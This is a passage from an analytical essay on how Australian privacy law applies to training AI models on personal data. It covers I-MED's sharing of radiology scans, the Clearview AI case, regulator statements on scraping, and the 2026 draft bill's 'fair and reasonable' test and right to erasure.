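The scans were still health information about named patients when I-MED began de-identifying them for sharing. The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* states that de-identifying personal information is itself a use for a secondary purpose, so I-MED needed consent or an exception for that step. It had no consent, and the OAIC does not say which exception applied.

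I-MED has a good answer in the OAIC's 2018 guide, which calls de-identification a "normal business practice". A footnote adds that de-identification is generally incidental to the primary purpose of collection, so a privacy policy doesn't have to mention it. The guide was available when I-MED began sharing data in 2020, while the stricter statement about AI training came out more than two years after the sharing ended.

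The two positions are not necessarily in conflict. De-identifying records could be a secondary use that patients would reasonably expect and that is directly related to their care. This is easy to accept when a clinic strips names from old files for security or an internal audit, but harder when it does so to supply a commercial AI venture that it partly owns. If the exception covers both, a company can ask whether patients expected de-identification and avoid asking whether they expected AI training. It is a pity that Kind didn't settle this, because she could have done so in a sentence or two.

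Carter and Prictor raised another possibility, an exception for research relevant to public health or safety where getting consent is impracticable. The OAIC did not discuss whether I-MED could have met the exception's conditions.

### Whether patients should have a say

I-MED's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025) presents the project as a way to improve diagnosis and patient care. The company says it followed best-practice frameworks from the OAIC and CSIRO, the national science agency. Harrison.ai says its products help doctors find disease earlier and more accurately. Medical benefit is a serious reason to make data available, but it does not affect whether a patient is identifiable. It is more relevant to whether a company should need consent to use data that is already de-identified.

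Carter and Prictor noted that if researchers ask 200,000 people for consent to use old records, most won't reply, and the small, biased sample that remains may be useless. Australian ethics committees can waive consent when the risks are low, the benefits outweigh the harms and there is no reason to think participants would have refused. Published Annalise.ai research had ethics approval, in some cases with such a waiver. But approval for particular research projects does not show that a committee considered the whole transfer of up to 30 million patient studies.

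The two academics were still uneasy about I-MED's approach, and reported that some angry patients were avoiding its clinics. One alternative they described is "consent to governance", in which communities help set the rules for approving research and each person consents in advance to any use approved under those rules.

Enrico Coiera, who directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University, told CHOICE that patients should be asked before anyone uses their data to build AI, especially if they might be identifiable. He would agree to the use of his own de-identified data for non-commercial research, which would exclude a venture like Annalise.ai. CHOICE also cited a survey by the competition regulator in which 83% of Australians said companies should need approval before training AI on their personal data. The question covered personal data in general, so the result doesn't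 show how many would object to the use of a de-identified X-ray.

I-MED has since begun asking permission to use scans for AI training, InnovationAus reported, and a competitor, PRP Diagnostic Imaging, has done the same. Asking is evidently practicable for new scans, but it would be much harder for the millions that I-MED had already shared by January 2022, some from patients who have since moved or died.

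## Enforcement and the case for changing the law

I-MED has clinics across Australia and answered the OAIC's questions. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has been much harder to deal with. The office ruled against it in 2021, and it is still unclear whether the company complied.

### Clearview AI

Clearview built its database by scraping photographs from social media and other public websites. On 14 October 2021, more than two years before Kind took office, the Information Commissioner determined that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act, partly by collecting sensitive information without consent. That information included biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces that software can compare. Clearview had to stop collecting images from people in Australia and delete the ones it had, but was not fined.

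Clearview challenged the determination in a tribunal, which also found breaches. The company withdrew its challenge in August 2023, before the tribunal decided what it had to do about them, so the original orders still stand. In early 2024 some media reports alleged that Clearview was still collecting Australians' images. The OAIC (2024) noted that these reports contained no new information and relied on what Clearview had said in the tribunal the year before.

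On 21 August 2024 Kind announced that she was not satisfied further action against Clearview was warranted "at this time". She mentioned that the company had already faced regulators in at least three jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. But she called its practices at the time of the determination "troubling", and said they were becoming more common because of the drive to develop generative AI. She did not say whether Clearview had complied.

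In *Australia's privacy regulator drops face recognition case against predatory Clearview AI*, technology law researcher Matulionyte (2024) expressed disappointment with the decision and saw no evidence that Clearview had followed the order. Kind could have asked a court to enforce it but chose not to. Matulionyte blamed weak powers and a lack of resources, and noted that the OAIC's investigation of facial recognition at the retailers Bunnings and Kmart had already taken more than two years.

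A court case may not have achieved much. According to Matulionyte, France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview at least A$33 million, then imposed further penalties when it did not comply. Clearview had also overturned a British fine of A$14.5 million, on the ground that the UK authorities could not fine a foreign company. An Australian judgment would also have been hard to enforce, because a court has little leverage over a company that keeps its staff and money elsewhere. Kind's decision was therefore a defensible use of a small budget, but it let other foreign developers see that a company might ignore an Australian order and face no further action.

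### Pressure on the platforms

The OAIC has also tried to get the websites that host personal data to limit scraping. In August 2023, it and 11 other regulators said in a joint statement that public personal information is still subject to privacy law in most countries, and that social media companies must protect it from unlawful scraping. The regulators sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and discussed it with several of them.

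The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), published by Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD, has 16 signatories, including the OAIC. Platforms told the regulators that they limit how many profiles an account can visit and block suspicious traffic, but that scrapers now use AI to imitate real users. The regulators accepted that no safeguard stops all scraping. They said that permitting scraping in a contract does not by itself make it lawful, and reminded platforms that training AI on their own users' data must comply with privacy law.

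These statements aren't binding, but the approach is sensible because the OAIC can put pressure on a platform with millions of Australian users much more easily than on an unknown scraper. However, it can't do anything about the photographs that scrapers have already copied.

Kind also suggested in October 2024 that she might act against developers directly. InnovationAus' *Australia's privacy tsar sets sights on AI training* reported that the OAIC was considering regulatory action against several companies over AI training, and that Kind described the work as at a "pre-investigation phase". I-MED was probably one of them, since the office had begun its inquiries there the month before. It is unclear what happened to the others.

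### The "grey area"

After Crikey's reporting on I-MED, some lawyers said the case showed uncertainty in the law and possible grey areas. Kind disagreed, though Capital Brief's headline, *Privacy law is 'clear cut' on AI, commissioner Carly Kind says*, makes her position sound simpler than it was. She said she would question the term "grey area", but also called the use of data for AI training a "complex matter of statutory interpretation".

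Kind is right that the Act applies to AI training. The lawyers also have a point, because a company can know this and still not know whether its project is lawful. The OAIC has not settled when an opt-out is enough or which exception allowed I-MED to de-identify its scans. "Grey area" seems a fair description of both questions.

A law can be clear but too weak, so calling it clear is consistent with asking for a stronger one. The current Act requires a company to collect information by fair means, but APP 6 does not separately require later uses to be fair. A company that has consent or is covered by an exception can generally go ahead with a later use. In a 2025 submission, the OAIC supported a "fair and reasonable" test for the collection and use of personal information.

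### Privacy and productivity

The submission was part of a debate about whether privacy law holds back the economy. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was examining how Australia could benefit more from data and AI. According to an article Kind published with the I-MED report in July 2025, large technology companies had told the commission that enforcing robust privacy laws could endanger their ability to develop AI tools that raise productivity.

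Kind replied that AI will not deliver those gains unless the public trusts it. She cited the competition regulator's survey, in which 83% of Australians agreed that companies should seek consent before training AI, and her office's survey of attitudes to privacy, in which 84% wanted more control and choice over the collection and use of their information. People also ranked privacy as the third most important factor in choosing products and services, after quality and price.

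These figures show that Australians want to be asked. They are weaker evidence about productivity, because people can want more control over their data and still use an AI tool trained without their consent. Many people who want more privacy also use Facebook. Kind's argument would be stronger with evidence that businesses or consumers use AI less when they distrust how developers obtained the data.

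The two sides are also partly talking about different stages. The companies worry about building models, which may cost more or work less well with less data, while Kind is mostly concerned with whether people will use the finished products. Both could be right, in which case Australia would be trading some model quality for trust. Kind doesn't estimate the size of that trade-off, and neither do the companies, as she describes their argument.

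The Productivity Commission's interim report, in August 2025, was closer to the companies' position. According to an OAIC brief for Senate estimates, the report recommended giving organisations an alternative way to comply with the Act, by satisfying a "best interests" test. It also recommended against a right to erasure. The OAIC responded that reforms to increase productivity should have community trust as a key objective.

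The government's later draft legislation draws on both sides' positions. In *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*, the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery considers the draft's overhaul of some privacy principles to be in line with the Commission's 2025 report. But the draft includes a right to erasure and has no separate "best interests" pathway.

### The first notices

Parliament had already strengthened enforcement with the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. The Act raised civil penalties and gave the OAIC new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices, as MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* explains. It also created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Privacy Act reforms*.

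The OAIC announced the first notices on 3 December 2026. They came from a sweep, begun in January, of the privacy policies of about 60 businesses that collect information in person, and did not concern AI training. Crotty (2026) reported in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling* that one estate agent's policy referred to collecting information through "conversations" with its representatives but did not mention that the agent collected personal information at open houses, or why.

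The same powers could be useful against an AI developer whose privacy policy is vague about training. A notice is much quicker than a court case. However, the OAIC's *Privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight* gives the maximum penalty as A$66,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. A developer could also fix its policy without changing what it does with the data.

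### The fair and reasonable test

On 31 August 2026 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released draft legislation that would change the rules on AI training. In the Attorney-General's Department's media release, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the government promised that companies could no longer justify using information for purposes "Australians would never expect", but the draft is less strict than that.

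The *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a new set of rules. Any collection, use or disclosure of personal information would have to be lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", with some exceptions. A company would have to consider seven factors, none of which decides the matter alone. Meta's oldest public posts show how they might apply to training:

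| Factor | Public Facebook posts from 2007 |
|---|---|
| Whether a reasonable person would expect the use | Unlikely, because generative AI products did not exist |
| Whether it relates to the company's functions or activities | Yes, since Meta now develops AI |
| Whether the company is transparent | Weak, if Meta relies on a long privacy policy and a statement made in 2023 |
| Whether less information, or de-identified information, would do | Meta would have to justify using names and recognisable faces |
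| Whether people have genuine choice | Weak, if they can only hide their posts from everyone |
| The effect on privacy, the risk of harm, and whether these are proportionate to the benefits | Arguable, since one post may carry little risk but Meta gets much of the benefit |
| If the person is a child, the child's best interests | Difficult to satisfy for photos in a parent's album |

Meta would probably fail on these facts, but a company that gave people clear notice and an easy opt-out would have a much better chance, even if the use was unexpected. *Privacy Reform*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, states that consent would not be expressly required for unexpected or unrelated secondary uses. It also counts clear opt-outs as a way to give people genuine choice. The proposal would largely settle the confusion in the OAIC's guidance in favour of the looser reading.

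The draft's second factor also helps AI companies. It would count in a company's favour that training is related to what the company does, which a social network can easily show once it starts developing AI. The reasonable expectations exception, by contrast, requires a link between training and the original purpose. The Attorney-General's Department says the original purpose will "remain central" when a company finds a new use for information, but the draft doesn't list it as a factor. It would be better to add it.

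The test would apply to old data as well as new. If Meta trained another model on users' posts from 2007 after the law took effect, that training would have to be fair and reasonable.

### Public photographs and traded data

Under the draft, a developer would no longer need consent to collect sensitive information from a "publicly available document". The Attorney-General's Department intends that term to include social media posts, even on a site that requires an account, if any ordinary member of the public can create one. A developer would also not count as collecting sensitive information merely because it could infer someone's race from a photograph, unless it meant to use that information.

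This could weaken the next case against a company like Clearview. The 2021 determination relied partly on Clearview's failure to get consent, and a similar company could argue that it didn't need consent for photographs on public websites. The OAIC could reply that the company made the biometric templates itself rather than finding them in a public document. It could also argue that building a face-matching database from people's holiday photos is neither fair nor reasonable. That argument seems likely to succeed, but it is less certain than one based on the absence of consent.

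The draft is stricter about "trading" personal information, which includes disclosing it for money or anything else of value. An organisation would need consent to do this, with limited exceptions. The social media company in the OAIC's example, which licenses a model trained on old posts, might avoid this rule if the model disclosed no personal information. The company would need its users' consent if it sold the posts themselves to another developer.

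De-identification would also become harder to rely on. The draft makes clear that someone may be identifiable even if nobody knows their name, for example because a company can single them out by a pseudonym or other identifier. I-MED's hashed patient numbers may have worked as identifiers of this kind, so a similar company would find it harder to show that its data was de-identified. It would also have to check regularly whether its de-identification still worked. Alternatively, it could seek ethics approval, because the draft exempts approved human research from the privacy principles if it meets the Commissioner's guidelines.

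### The right to erasure

The draft would let people ask a "large digital platform" to destroy the personal information it holds about them. An online service would qualify if its corporate group has worldwide revenue of at least A$500 million, or if the service averages at least 2.5 million users a month in Australia. Meta would qualify, but Clearview probably would not. The largest chatbot companies would qualify if their products fall within the categories of online service the draft covers.

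The right is fairly simple to apply to posts in a training dataset, which the platform can find and delete, but much harder to apply once a model has learned from them. A person would first have to show that the company "holds" their information in the model, and the draft does not specify when it does. Even then, the company could refuse if it had taken reasonable steps and destroying the information was still unreasonable or impracticable because of "technical impossibility or infeasibility". Removing one person's influence from a large model without retraining it is difficult, so companies would probably use this exception often.

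The draft contains a similar exception for requests to see personal information, and the Attorney-General's Department warns that a company that deliberately designs its systems to make access impossible is unlikely to have taken reasonable steps. If regulators took the same approach to erasure, a developer that kept no record of its training data might have trouble relying on the erasure exception. The right to erasure would have most effect on future models, since a platform can't train on a post it has deleted.

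### Reactions to the draft

The OAIC supported a fair and reasonable test about a year before the draft, so its support doesn't amount to approval of the exception for public documents or the looser approach to consent. IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world-first 'fair and reasonable' test for data collection* welcomed the test as a way around many of the loopholes companies use to justify their handling of data.

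Law firms that advise business were more worried. Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* warned that companies may find the test hard to apply and over-lawyer their decisions. This concern is reasonable for AI training, because two careful lawyers could weigh the same seven factors and disagree. Guidance with worked examples would help, and the government expects the OAIC to provide it.

Gilbert + Tobin also noted that consent alone would no longer be enough. This may be the most useful part of the reform for AI training, because a developer that persuaded people to click "agree" would still have to show that it used their data fairly.

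In *A new era for privacy* (2026), Allens objected to the cost of reviewing practices and documents across the economy, and questioned how far the government had considered productivity. It called for companies to have at least two years to prepare. Allens also noted that the OAIC must publish a children's online privacy code by 10 December 2026, but based its draft on the existing principles and would have to rewrite it to fit the new ones.

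Some reforms that privacy advocates might have expected are missing. A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026) lists as missing the removal of the small business exemption and a direct right of action, which would let people sue a company themselves for breaching the Act. The gap for small start-ups that scrape their training data would therefore remain. The government is also considering ways to make the OAIC's enforcement more efficient, but has not yet drafted those provisions.

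Submissions on the draft bill closed on 18 September 2026. Its table of commencement dates is blank. The existing privacy principles continue to apply to AI training unless Parliament passes the bill and the new rules take effect.
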